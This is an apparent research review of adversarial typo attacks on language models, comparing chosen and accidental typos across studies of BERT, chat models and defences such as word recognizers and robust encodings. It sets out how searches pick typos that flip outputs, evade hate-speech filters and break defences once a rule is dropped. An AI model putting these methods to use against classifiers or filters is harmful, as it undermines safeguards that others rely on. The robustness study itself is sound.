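*Wronging a Right* (2018), a paper on grammatical error detection, used genuine errors as a control. A human evaluator tried to pick out 50 artificial sentences mixed with 50 genuine ungrammatical ones, in a separate test for each of three ways of generating errors. The reported scores imply that the evaluator flagged 16, 22 and 14 sentences, of which 13, 14 and 7 were artificial, so half of those flagged in the third test were genuine. The study had only one evaluator and tested grammatical errors rather than typing errors, so its results don't show how readers judge typos, but the same design would work for them.

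*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of error correction in Chinese professional writing, had two annotators judge 200 errors inserted for the study and 200 real ones, with 50 of each error type in both sets. Both annotators judged 71.5% of the inserted errors natural. The interpretation of that figure can depend heavily on how many of the real errors, which served as the control, they also judged natural.

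Each annotator judged 28.5% of the inserted errors to be artificial, but one also judged 10.5% of the real errors to be artificial, and the other 20.5%. The difference between inserted and real errors is therefore 18 percentage points for one annotator and only 8 for the other. The errors included wrong facts, grammar and punctuation as well as misspellings, so these numbers can't replace the missing figures for typos alone.

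A similar test for adversarial typos could start with reviews that people had typed and posted without fixing every error. Researchers would correct each review, then use an attack to add as many typos to the corrected version as the original had. This would give three versions of the same text: clean, as typed, and attacked. The as-typed version would keep the human errors where people made them. Each reader would see only one version of a text, and the instructions wouldn't mention character changes.

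If readers suspect about 30% of the attacked texts, the test would need around 1,250 ratings per version, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points from the texts as typed. With 603 ratings per version, the number Tonni and colleagues collected, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, roughly half the gap they found between misspelled and clean reviews.

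## How much more damage does a chosen typo do than an accidental one?

Even if adversarial typos looked exactly like human slips, they would do more damage, because a search can try many typos and keep the worst. Suppose a text allows $n$ different edits, and each one makes the model fail with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them works is

$$P(\text{some edit works})=1-(1-p)^n$$

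If $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 200, a typist who makes one of the 200 typos at random causes a failure 1% of the time, while an attacker who can test them all succeeds about 87% of the time. The attacker can use the same kinds of typos as the typist and succeeds more often because of the extra attempts. With 10 typos to test, the attacker's probability of success would be 9.6%, and with 50 it would be 39.5%.

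### When edits succeed or fail together

In practice, different edits to the same text don't succeed or fail independently. A classifier that gives its answer a probability of only 57%, as with the Soweto item, may fail on many different typos, while one that gives its answer 99% may withstand nearly all of them. Suppose one text in ten is fragile, so that each edit has a 10% chance of working on it, and no edit works on the other nine. The average success rate per edit is still 1%, but the attacker now succeeds on only 10% of texts instead of 87%, because more attempts don't help with the other nine.

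Failures can also be more evenly spread than chance would make them. If exactly two of the 200 edits work on every text, the average is again 1%, and the attacker always succeeds. Whatever the dependence between edits, the result must lie in this range, where $p$ is the average probability:

$$p\;\le\;P(\text{some edit works})\;\le\;\min(1,\,np)$$

If each of 200 possible edits causes an error on 1% of inputs, a randomly chosen edit succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who picks the best edit for each input could succeed on anywhere from 1% to 100% of inputs, depending on how often the edits work on the same ones. Researchers can't calculate a worst-case score from an average-case score, so they have to measure both on the same model.

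Ratios of chosen-typo failures to accidental-typo failures can also mislead. An attack can't succeed on more than 100% of texts, so chosen typos can be at most 100 times as damaging as accidental ones if accidental typos cause failures 1% of the time, and at most four times as damaging if they cause failures 25% of the time. A model that gets worse at handling ordinary typos can therefore have a smaller ratio without becoming harder to attack.

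### BERT and the choice of word

In an early comparison, Sun and colleagues tested BERT on the same three kinds of misspelled film-review sentences they gave human readers. BERT had to label 872 sentences as positive or negative. The table shows its accuracy.

| Typos allowed | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
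| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

A single typo in the most influential word lowered BERT's performance by 23.9 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a typo in a random word and 1.2 for one in the least influential word. This suggests that a chosen typo does about three and a half times as much damage as an accidental one.

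But the column for random words can't show the effect of random typos alone. With ten typos, BERT's accuracy fell to 39.3%, and it varied little over five repetitions. The task has two possible answers, so if random typos had simply made the sentences unreadable, BERT would have been guessing and would have been right about half the time. To do clearly worse than that, it must have received typos selected for producing wrong answers.

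The published algorithm may explain this. After picking a word, it lists the possible typos and runs the model on each. It stops as soon as one produces a wrong answer, and otherwise continues from a misspelled version of the sentence. The algorithm covers only the most and least influential words, so it doesn't show how the random test worked. The simplest explanation is that Sun and colleagues picked the word at random and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, which would make the typo adversarial even though the word was random.

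This would explain the drop below 50%. If any typo along the way makes the model answer wrongly, the sentence counts as an error even if a later typo restores the right answer, so accuracy can keep falling toward zero. This also casts doubt on the claim that accuracy in the first column converges to chance, since there is no particular reason for it to settle near 50% when the search stops at the first wrong answer. Sun and colleagues say it levels off because the search keeps returning to influential words that it has already misspelled. Random selection keeps reaching new words, which is probably why it did more damage from seven typos onward.

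If this reading is right, 6.8 points overstates the damage from an accidental typo, because a typist doesn't try every slip on a word and keep the most damaging one. The true ratio would be more than three and a half. The three columns do compare the choice of word fairly, and that choice made a large difference.

The results for question answering fit the same interpretation. Sun and colleagues had BERT find answers in a passage after misspelling one word of each question. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 80.4% to 23.6% when they misspelled the most influential word, 35.6% with a random word and 41.8% with the least influential. A single accidental typo in the least important word seems unlikely to nearly halve a model's score. The drop is much more plausible if the algorithm tried every typo until the answer changed, especially since adding or dropping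 a single word from the answer counts as a failure.

Sun and colleagues also tested two older classifiers on the typos chosen against BERT. A single typo lowered their accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 22.6 for BERT in the same test. (BERT's accuracy with one typo is 70.3% in this test and 69.0% in the main one.) Most of the damage to BERT therefore seems to have come from tailoring the typos to BERT. The remaining quarter or so is closer to the damage an accidental typo does when it falls in an important word.

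### Comparing one search with another

HotFlip's baseline has a similar problem, though Ebrahimi and colleagues are open about it. They compared HotFlip with an attacker that tries random letter changes, queries the classifier, and keeps the changes that work best. HotFlip did much better, fooling the classifier on more than 90% of news items even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. But both attackers choose their typos, so the comparison shows how much the gradients help a search, not how HotFlip's typos compare with accidental ones.

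A second experiment better shows how unusual HotFlip's typos are. Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained the classifier on misspelled texts and attacked it again. Training on the random letter changes found by the baseline's cruder search gave almost no protection, lowering HotFlip's success rate only from 98.16% to 95.63%, while training on HotFlip's own changes lowered it to 69.32%.

Typos can also do great damage without a search for the most harmful ones, if there are enough of them. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) misspelled every word in a sentence, using either natural errors or artificial edits, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Ebrahimi and colleagues summarize the result as showing that translation systems that read text character by character were overly sensitive even to random changes. But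 hardly anyone misspells every word, and HotFlip needed to change only about 4% of the characters in a news item, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of edits fixed.

### The same number of typos in a chatbot's question

Gan and colleagues made such a comparison on language models that write out their reasoning. They compared the Adversarial Typo Attack with a random baseline at four edits. The baseline takes errors from the same list but picks words and letters at random, without using the model. The table shows average accuracy on three tests: GSM8K (school maths problems), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects).

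| Model | No typos | Random typos | Four chosen typos | Extra damage from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% | 9.3 points |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 8.0 points |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% | 9.1 points |

Chosen typos did eight to nine points more damage than random ones to all three models. The ratios vary much more: chosen typos did about five times as much damage as random ones to Mistral-7B, 16 times as much to Vicuna-33B and 28 times as much to Gemma-7B. The last two ratios mean little because random typos did those models almost no harm. On the maths problems, Gemma-7B scored slightly higher with random typos (40.3%) than without them (39.9%).

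The published numbers contain two small inconsistencies. The paper gives Gemma-7B's loss from chosen typos as 6.3 points, but its averages imply 8.3. It also gives two scores for Mistral-7B on MMLU without typos, 56.6% in this comparison and 54.6% elsewhere. Neither inconsistency changes the overall result, although if the lower score is correct, random typos did not lower Mistral-7B's score on that test.

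On the maths problems, one chosen typo cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, while the random baseline cut it to 39.2%. If that baseline used four edits, as the comparison implies, one chosen typo did slightly more damage than four random ones.

The formula for a maximum gives a rough idea of how hard the search had to work. Averaged over the three tests, random typos cost Mistral-7B 5.2% of its correct answers and chosen typos cost it 23.8%. If $m$ is the number of independent random sets of typos from which an attacker would have to pick the worst to do equal damage, then

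$$1-(1-0.052)^m=0.238,\qquad m\approx 5$$

This is approximate, since typos sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one, which hides some of the failures. But five is small for an attack that tests a batch of candidates for every edit. The candidates are probably far from independent, and the search selects for refusals rather than wrong answers. A better search might well do more damage with the same four edits.

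### Damage that carries over to other models

The typos in the Vicuna-33B row were chosen against Mistral-7B, yet they lowered Vicuna-33B's score by 9.7 points, not much less than the 11.9 points they took off Mistral-7B's. The typos chosen against BERT, by contrast, lost most of their effect on other classifiers.

One explanation is that the search finds words that matter to any model. In the maths problems, it chose "many", "much", "two", "each" and "total" especially often. Another explanation is that some typos damage the question itself, as when "Time-bound" became "Tie-bound". A wrong answer to such a question doesn't necessarily show a weakness in the model. To measure how much of the nine-point gap comes from the models, people would have to solve the misspelled questions too.

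A chosen typo does little damage if it goes in an unimportant place. Gan and colleagues also tried an existing attack that applies DeepWordBug to the instructions in a prompt but not to the question. It lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, less than random typos in the question did.

The next table shows accuracy on the maths problems as the number of chosen typos rises. Each of the first four models was tested with typos chosen against it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were tested on samples of 100 problems, with typos chosen against Mistral-7B.

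| Model | No typos | 1 typo | 2 typos | 4 typos | 8 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 15.1% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| ChatGPT | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% |

Eight typos reduced the number of correct answers by 56% for Mistral-7B, 19% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. Gan and colleagues go too far in concluding that typos have a negligible influence on models that understand text about as well as people do. GPT-4's accuracy still fell by seven percentage points, even though the typos weren't chosen to target it. GPT-4 also wasn't tested with random typos, so we can't tell whether the gap between chosen and accidental typos is smaller for it than for the other models.

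### What accidental typos cost newer models

Researchers have tested many newer models on typos that don't depend on the model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, made one typo in 10% of the words in each prompt, either replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. The table shows average accuracy on four tests, which cover reading comprehension, physical common sense, continuing a passage and school maths.

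| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

Neighbouring-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points and GPT-4o's by 8.0, so the newer model wasn't clearly more robust. Inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" made hardly any difference, so the extra text isn't the problem. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean maths problems, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters.

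These losses are far larger than the ones random typos caused in Gan and colleagues' experiment. Both studies tested a version of Mistral-7B on the same maths test, and a tenth of the words in a typical problem is probably four or five. Zhu and colleagues' random swaps lowered the model's score by 19.6 points, while four *chosen* typos lowered it by 16.6 points in Gan and colleagues' study. Comparing the accidental figure from one paper with the chosen figure from the other would therefore lead a reader to conclude that accidents do more harm.

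Altered numbers may be part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers are the main cause of failure on maths problems, so their edits evidently changed digits. If a slip turns 15 apples into 16, a model that correctly solves the altered problem is still marked wrong. Any typist can make this kind of error, but the resulting failure isn't the model's fault.

The figures vary widely even within the paper. In the main experiment, swapped letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's maths score from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a separate test with 500 problems and the same share of words altered, they lowered it only from 69.4% to 68.2%. Neighbouring-key typos lowered the score by 18.0 points in the main experiment and 5.2 in the separate test. With differences that large for one model on one task, a gap of a few points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o means very little.

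### Not all accidents are alike

MulTypo doesn't change numbers or first letters, and its typos were often milder. With one typo for every ten words, the Gemma 3 models' average English score rose from 56.4 to 57.5, according to *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Their scores fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. The Qwen models' scores fell by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali.

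The effect also depended on the task. At the same rate, Qwen models did about as well as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but dropped from over 50 to about 45 on reading comprehension. Maths scores fell most as typos became more common. Some of that drop may be due to the experiment's 200-token limit on answers, since a typo that only made a model write a longer solution could have caused it to be cut off before the answer.

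The study also tested one model, Gemma 3 4B, on typos from three sources at equal rates: a naive generator that ignores keyboard layout, MulTypo, and misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows the maths scores.

| Typos as a share of words | Naive generator | Wikipedia misspellings | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

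At the lowest of the three rates, which is the closest to ordinary typing, the human misspellings and MulTypo's imitations did about equal damage, and the naive typos did more. A test that changes letters without regard to the keyboard may therefore overstate how much damage accidental typos do.

At higher rates, the human misspellings did much more damage than MulTypo's. Across five tasks and three rates, the model scored highest with MulTypo's typos in 12 of 15 cases, although the study describes their effects as generally lying between those of the other two. MulTypo may understate the damage done by human error. The Wikipedia data may also overstate it, because some of its edits replace a word with one of a different meaning.

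Some common errors in other writing systems also do little harm. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, eleven models lost accuracy when a simulated typist hit wrong keys or typed keys in the wrong order. Choosing the wrong word among several that sound the same, an easy mistake in Japanese, had relatively little effect. The key-order errors are less realistic than they sound, because the program swapped two randomly selected keys that weren't necessarily next to each other.

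Korean typists enter individual letters, called jamo, which the computer assembles into syllable blocks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, misspelled between 5% and 25% of the syllables in 35,030 exam questions. At the highest rate, accuracy fell by up to 10.0 points for a model with 7.8 billion parameters and 7.0 points for one with 4 billion. Deleting the spaces between words had almost no effect on accuracy. In English, by contrast, extra spaces were the most common edit in the results of Gan and colleagues' search.

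### Has the gap narrowed?

The available results don't settle whether the gap in damage between chosen and accidental typos is smaller for newer models. In the experiments on large language models described here, only Gan and colleagues tested both kinds of typo on the same models and tasks, and their models date from 2023 and early 2024. The later experiments tested only accidental typos.

Larger models tend to lose less to accidental typos. With typos equal to 10% of the words, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9% of its average score, the middle one 5.7% and the largest 3.7%. The Qwen models showed no such trend, with losses of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also found that larger models kept more of their accuracy with typos in up to 16 tokens, though they still lost some. That experiment used only questions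 that each model had answered correctly without typos. Some of those answers must have been lucky, and almost any change of wording can undo a lucky answer, so part of the loss may have nothing to do with spelling.

When a model loses less to accidental typos, the gap between accidental and chosen typos can shrink by one measure and grow by another. Suppose a model improves so that each typo works 0.5% of the time instead of 1%. Accidental damage halves, but the formula for independent edits still gives an attacker with 200 attempts a 63% chance of success, down from 87%. The difference between the attacker's success rate and the accidental rate falls from 86 to about 63 percentage points, while the ratio between them rises from 87 to 127.

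In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested both kinds of typo on typed decision models, which are more recent systems but not chatbots. These models assign a probability to each option the user supplies, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. Software can then accept only decisions above a probability threshold, set high enough that, say, 95% of the accepted ones should be right. Brom found that ordinary typing noise was enough to break this guarantee if the threshold had been set using clean text. An adversarial typo could overturn a decision even when the model had given it a probability of 0.9999.

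This isn't a contradiction, because the probability estimates how often such decisions are right, not how many misspellings of the text would leave the decision unchanged. A single overturned decision doesn't show how common such typos are, and it can't be compared with a loss of average accuracy.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to identify a typo and infer what the writer meant. In one of Lee and Lee's examples, a model rewrote a badly garbled question in correct Korean before solving it. All four of their main models scored higher when they reasoned step by step, with or without typos. But typos lowered the scores of three of them by more points with this reasoning than without it. The table shows the results for letters typed in the wrong order, averaged over the five error rates.

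| Model | Direct answer, clean and with typos | Loss | Step by step, clean and with typos | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 41.9%, 38.4% | 3.5 points | 45.2%, 41.1% | 4.1 points |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 47.2%, 41.4% | 5.8 points | 49.7%, 44.8% | 4.9 points |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5%, 46.2% | 3.3 points | 57.1%, 52.1% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5%, 46.4% | 4.1 points | 53.7%, 47.5% | 6.2 points |

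Wrong letters and missing final consonants gave the same pattern, with the same exception. The step-by-step instructions also warned the models about typos, but the warning probably isn't what helped, since a warning alone changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. Reasoning made these models better at the exam but no less sensitive to spelling.

Unlike the Korean models, GPT-5.4 did worse on prompts with typos when it reasoned before answering. Zhu and colleagues ran it with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. On clean prompts, it scored 90.8% without reasoning and 90.5% with it. With neighbouring-key typos, the scores were 81.5% and 75.8%, and with swapped letters they were 85.8% and 81.8%. Given how much the results for Llama-3.1-8B varied within the same paper, this finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

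These tests all used accidental typos. Gan and colleagues tested chosen typos, but they told every model to think step by step. Their results show that chosen typos can cause errors even when a model reasons, but not whether the same models would have done better or worse without reasoning. Writing out the reasoning also gives a misreading more steps to affect. In one of their examples, a maths problem about the number of novels a writer produced had "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has". Partway through its solution, the model mixed up this year's novels with last year's, and it carried the mistake through to the final answer.

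## Do attacks still work when limited to plausible errors?

In early tests, attacks did great damage even under rules that kept them close to human typing, although such rules should reduce the damage by leaving fewer typos to choose from. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues let their attack edit only the inner letters of longer words. A single edit per film review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and a second edit lowered it to 24.6%. In a small check, readers could correctly tell whether a review was positive or negative for 48 of 50 misspelled reviews that had fooled a model, compared with 49 of 50 unedited ones.

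The table shows BERT's accuracy when the attack could use only one kind of edit. The second column gives the number of ways to make that edit in the word "beautiful".

| Permitted edit | Options in "beautiful" | Accuracy after one edit | Accuracy after two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap adjacent letters | 6 | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| Drop a letter | 7 | 59.2% | 39.9% |
| Replace a letter with a neighbouring key | about 30 | 54.3% | 34.9% |
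| Add any letter | 208 | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Any of these | about 250 | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Accuracy falls as the attack has more possible edits to choose from. Even a single swap, the type of edit with the fewest options, made BERT get 29% of its originally correct answers wrong. Additions alone lowered accuracy almost as much as all four types of edit combined. They are also the least restricted type, because the attack may add any letter, while a typist who hits an extra key is more likely to hit one nearby.

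An older classifier that looked up whole words in a dictionary lost less accuracy than BERT did, falling from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit. The number of options open to the attack also explains this difference. Such a model treats most misspellings of a word the same way, so the attack has fewer distinct edits to try.

### Correcting the typos first

Predictable typos are also easier to undo. Pruthi and colleagues put a word recognizer in front of the classifier, so that the classifier reads the recognizer's guesses instead of the original text. The recognizer works in three steps:

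1. It records each word's first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between.
2. A small neural network reads the whole sentence in this form and predicts the intended word at each position, from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.
3. If the network predicts that a word is outside its vocabulary, the recognizer puts in a neutral word, "a".

"Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same first letter, last letter and set of inner letters, so the recognizer can't distinguish them. BERT with this defence therefore scored 88.3% on clean reviews and the same after one or two swaps chosen by the attack. Its accuracy fell to 81.1% after one dropped letter, 78.8% after one neighbouring-key replacement and 78.0% after one added letter. When the attack could choose among all four types of edit, accuracy was 75.0% after one edit and 68.0% after two.

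The noisy channel model shows why plausible errors should be easier to correct. Given a string $x$, a corrector of this type picks the word

$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_{w}\;P(x\mid w)\,P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is how likely the word is in that place. A plausible typo has a high $P(x\mid w)$ for the word the writer intended, which gives that word an advantage over its rivals. "Moof" points to "mood" rather than "moon", because f is next to d and far from n. The last letter of "mooP" offers no such clue, so the corrector has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

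Plausible errors aren't always easier to correct, though. "Acress" is a plausible error for several words, and a corrector that only looks for non-words will miss "nuclear risks". People often leave out letters, which gives the corrector less information. Pruthi and colleagues also tested an existing spelling corrector, After the Deadline, on reviews with a random typo in every longer word. It got about 7% of words wrong when the typos were swaps or neighbouring keys, and about 13% when they were additions or dropped letters.

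The most accurate recognizer was a weaker defence than a less accurate one. It used a second network, with a much larger vocabulary, for words that the first didn't recognize. It misread only 6.9% of words, compared with 10.6% for the version that replaced unrecognized words with "a", but the classifier's accuracy under attack was lower, at 73.0% instead of 75.0%. A recognizer that can make many different mistakes gives the attack more ways to change the classifier's input than one that always falls back on "a".

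On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, this spelling-correction defence lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because it replaced correctly spelled names. But it raised accuracy on text with two adversarially chosen typos from 31.0% to 82.5%.

### Spellings that people have used

The inner-letter rules are a guess at which typos are acceptable. ANTHRO is more directly linked to human writing because it takes its spellings from online texts. Le and colleagues compared it with TextBugger, which makes up misspellings, on three samples of 200 texts per task. The table shows how often each attack changed a correct label. RoBERTa is a later relative of BERT, and the version in this test distinguishes capital from lower-case letters.

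| Task | BERT: ANTHRO | BERT: TextBugger | RoBERTa: ANTHRO | RoBERTa: TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 72% | 76% | 84% | 77% |
| Hate speech | 82% | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| Cyberbullying | 71% | 78% | 78% | 72% |

Using only human spellings lowered the attack's success rate against BERT by 4 to 12 percentage points. Against RoBERTa, ANTHRO did better than TextBugger. Le and colleagues attribute this to capitals, as in "democRATs", which only ANTHRO uses and this version of BERT ignores.

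ANTHRO's spellings were also harder to correct. The researchers added NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector, to models that already converted accented and lookalike characters to plain letters. Averaged over both models and all three tasks, TextBugger's success rate fell by 14.7 points to 66.3%, while ANTHRO's fell by 7.5 points to 73.7%. Le and colleagues point out that such correctors learn from lists of common misspellings and program-generated typos, and that the spellings people invent are more varied.

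Many of ANTHRO's spellings are deliberate, so its results don't necessarily contradict the idea that plausible errors are easier to correct. People who write "ign0rant" to get past a filter have reason to avoid spellings that software can recognize. The results therefore show that an attack loses little effectiveness when restricted to human spellings, but not that the same is true for accidental ones. The search can also keep misspelling words until the label changes or it runs out of words, so a comment may contain more misspellings than a person would use, even if people have used each one.

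### A typo in every word

Jones and colleagues let an attack make one character edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The attack can turn "the movie was miserable" into "thae mvie wis misreable", one of 431,842,320 permitted versions. A film review has about $10^{97}$ permitted versions on average, compared with 5 million if the attack can edit only two words.

They tested several defences on six language tasks. The table shows average accuracy.

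| System | No typos | After a heuristic search | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | Too many versions to check |
| BERT, also trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | Too many versions to check |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | Too many versions to check |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The typo corrector is the word recognizer from the 2019 work, retrained for each task. The corrector's 35.3% is an upper bound and the 71.3% for robust encodings is exact, so the gap is at least 36 points.

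Robust encodings protect a model by giving it less detail. Jones and colleagues took 100,000 common words and grouped many that can turn into the same typo. "At" and "aunt", for example, can both become "aut". The system replaces every word with the most frequent member of its group, and treats a typo as the most frequent word it could have come from. If "at" and "aunt" are in one group, the classifier receives "at" for both words and for "aut", so the typo has no effect.

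Larger groups handle more typos but remove more distinctions between words, so accuracy on clean text fell by 10.1 points. The grouping also makes it possible to calculate the exact score, because all the permitted misspellings produce the same encoded text for 66% of the film reviews, and most of the others have only a few encodings to check.

### Could a person make that many errors?

Hardly any adult writes text with a typo in every word. Suppose a writer leaves a typo in each word with probability $r$, independently of the others. The probability of at least $k$ typos in $n$ words is

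$$P(K\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}r^{j}(1-r)^{n-j}$$

The table gives the results for a 20-word sentence. The error rates are illustrative, not measurements.

| Share of words with a typo | At least 1 typo | At least 2 | At least 4 | All 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 6% | 0.06% | about $10^{-34}$ |
| 5% | 64% | 26% | 1.6% | about $10^{-26}$ |
| 10% | 88% | 61% | 13% | $10^{-20}$ |

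One or two typos in a sentence are ordinary at any of these rates. Four are rare for a writer who misspells one word in 20, and 20 typos are practically impossible for any of the three writers. Real errors cluster, so heavily misspelled sentences are more common than the formula implies. A young child or someone typing on a phone while walking may have a much higher error rate. But even a writer who misspells half of all words would misspell every word in only about one in a million 20-word sentences.

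A text can therefore be implausible even if every typo in it is plausible. "Mvie" drops a letter and "misreable" swaps two, and either could be a genuine slip. In longer words, the heuristic search tried only dropping inner letters, which is among the errors people most often fail to correct. Its texts differ from human typing mainly in how many such errors they can contain and which words contain them. A text can also have an ordinary number of typos but be implausible because a typo is very odd, as in a sentence whose only typo is "mooP".

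Jones and colleagues consider their large attack set a strength, because it forces a system to cope with subtle misspellings that smaller sets leave out. This makes sense for a guarantee, since a model that is right on every permitted version of a text is also right on the versions with one or two typos. The 71.3% accuracy is therefore a minimum for texts from these tasks with fewer typos of the same kinds.

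A low score against a less restricted attack, however, doesn't mean a model will do as badly against a more restricted one. In the 2019 tests on film reviews, the typo corrector's accuracy was 75.0% after one chosen typo, 68.0% after two, and 53.2% when the attack could edit every word. Someone who saw only the 53.2% figure would underestimate how well the corrector handles a typical misspelled review.

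When Jones and colleagues limited the number of words the attack could edit, four were enough to bring the accuracy of robust encodings down to the worst case. According to the table, that is still an unusual number for one sentence, but far from impossible.

### Keeping and dropping the rules

Both defences rely on the attack following the rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this by running Charmer on film reviews with all five rules they had criticized, then dropping one rule at a time. The table shows Charmer's success rate.

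| Rule dropped | Against the typo corrector | Against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Never edit the same word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Never edit words of fewer than four characters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Never change the last letter | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Never change the first letter | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Change only lower-case English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

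The 0.96% fits the guarantee for robust encodings and shows that the guarantee holds when attacks follow its rules. But dropping one rule was enough to break the defence.

How much this matters for plausible errors depends on the rule. Without the lower-case rule, Charmer can put symbols and capitals in the middle of words, which few typists do by accident. It can also add or remove spaces, which many do. The rules about first and last letters exclude many plausible errors, because people often mistype those letters. Typing "moof" for "mood" is an easy slip, but the guarantee for robust encodings doesn't cover it because it changes the last letter. A defence can therefore withstand nearly every typo the rules permit and still have no guarantee against many ordinary ones.

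But these tests don't show how often ordinary last-letter errors would get through. Even under all five rules, Charmer could replace a letter with any other lower-case letter. The researchers didn't run a test that allowed changes to last letters but limited replacements to neighbouring keys, which would have been closer to human typing.

The rules hardly helped an undefended BERT, lowering Charmer's success rate from 100% to 96.65% and raising the average number of edits from 1.47 to 1.86. For most reviews, the attack therefore needed no more typos than a careless writer might leave in. The rules seem to hinder attacks more when only one edit is allowed. Charmer succeeded 64% of the time with one unrestricted edit, while the 2019 attack succeeded about 49% of the time with one edit to an inner letter. The two tests used separately trained copies of BERT, so the difference is approximate.

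Film reviews may also be an easy case for a restricted attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the 2019 attack and an unrestricted Charmer on five tasks with BERT:

| Task | 2019 attack, inner letters only | Charmer, no typing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 90.9% | 100% |
| News items: topic | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 62.2% | 97.0% |
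| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 57.6% | 100% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 17.7% | 97.7% |

The gap is small for reviews and news but very large for the last task. The two attacks also search differently, so the rules can't be the only cause of the gap. But the only controlled test of the rules used the task with the second-smallest gap, and the rules might well have weakened Charmer more on other tasks.

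Charmer and the Adversarial Typo Attack were both tested on chat models, but neither test shows how much limiting an attack to plausible errors weakens it. Charmer's fast version fooled Llama 2 on 95.5% of film reviews with an average of 2.6 edits, but without any typing rules. The Adversarial Typo Attack lowered the accuracy of chat models from 2023 and 2024 with keyboard-like errors, as the previous section described, but it wasn't compared with an unrestricted version.

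### Setting the limits by human judgement

In all these tests, researchers chose the rules themselves. Morris and colleagues instead used human judgement to set limits on TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms rather than changing letters. On average, people who compared TextFooler's texts with the originals weren't sure that the meaning had survived.

The researchers then raised the attack's similarity thresholds to a level at which people generally agreed that the meaning was the same, and added a grammar checker. These stricter limits reduced TextFooler's success rate on five datasets from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%, a drop of 71 to 88 percentage points.

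The success rate dropped mainly because most of the original successes had relied on replacements that people wouldn't accept, such as changing "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A more thorough search helped only slightly. A slower method that sent the model more than 160 times as many queries raised the success rate under the strict limits from 10.6% to 12.0%.

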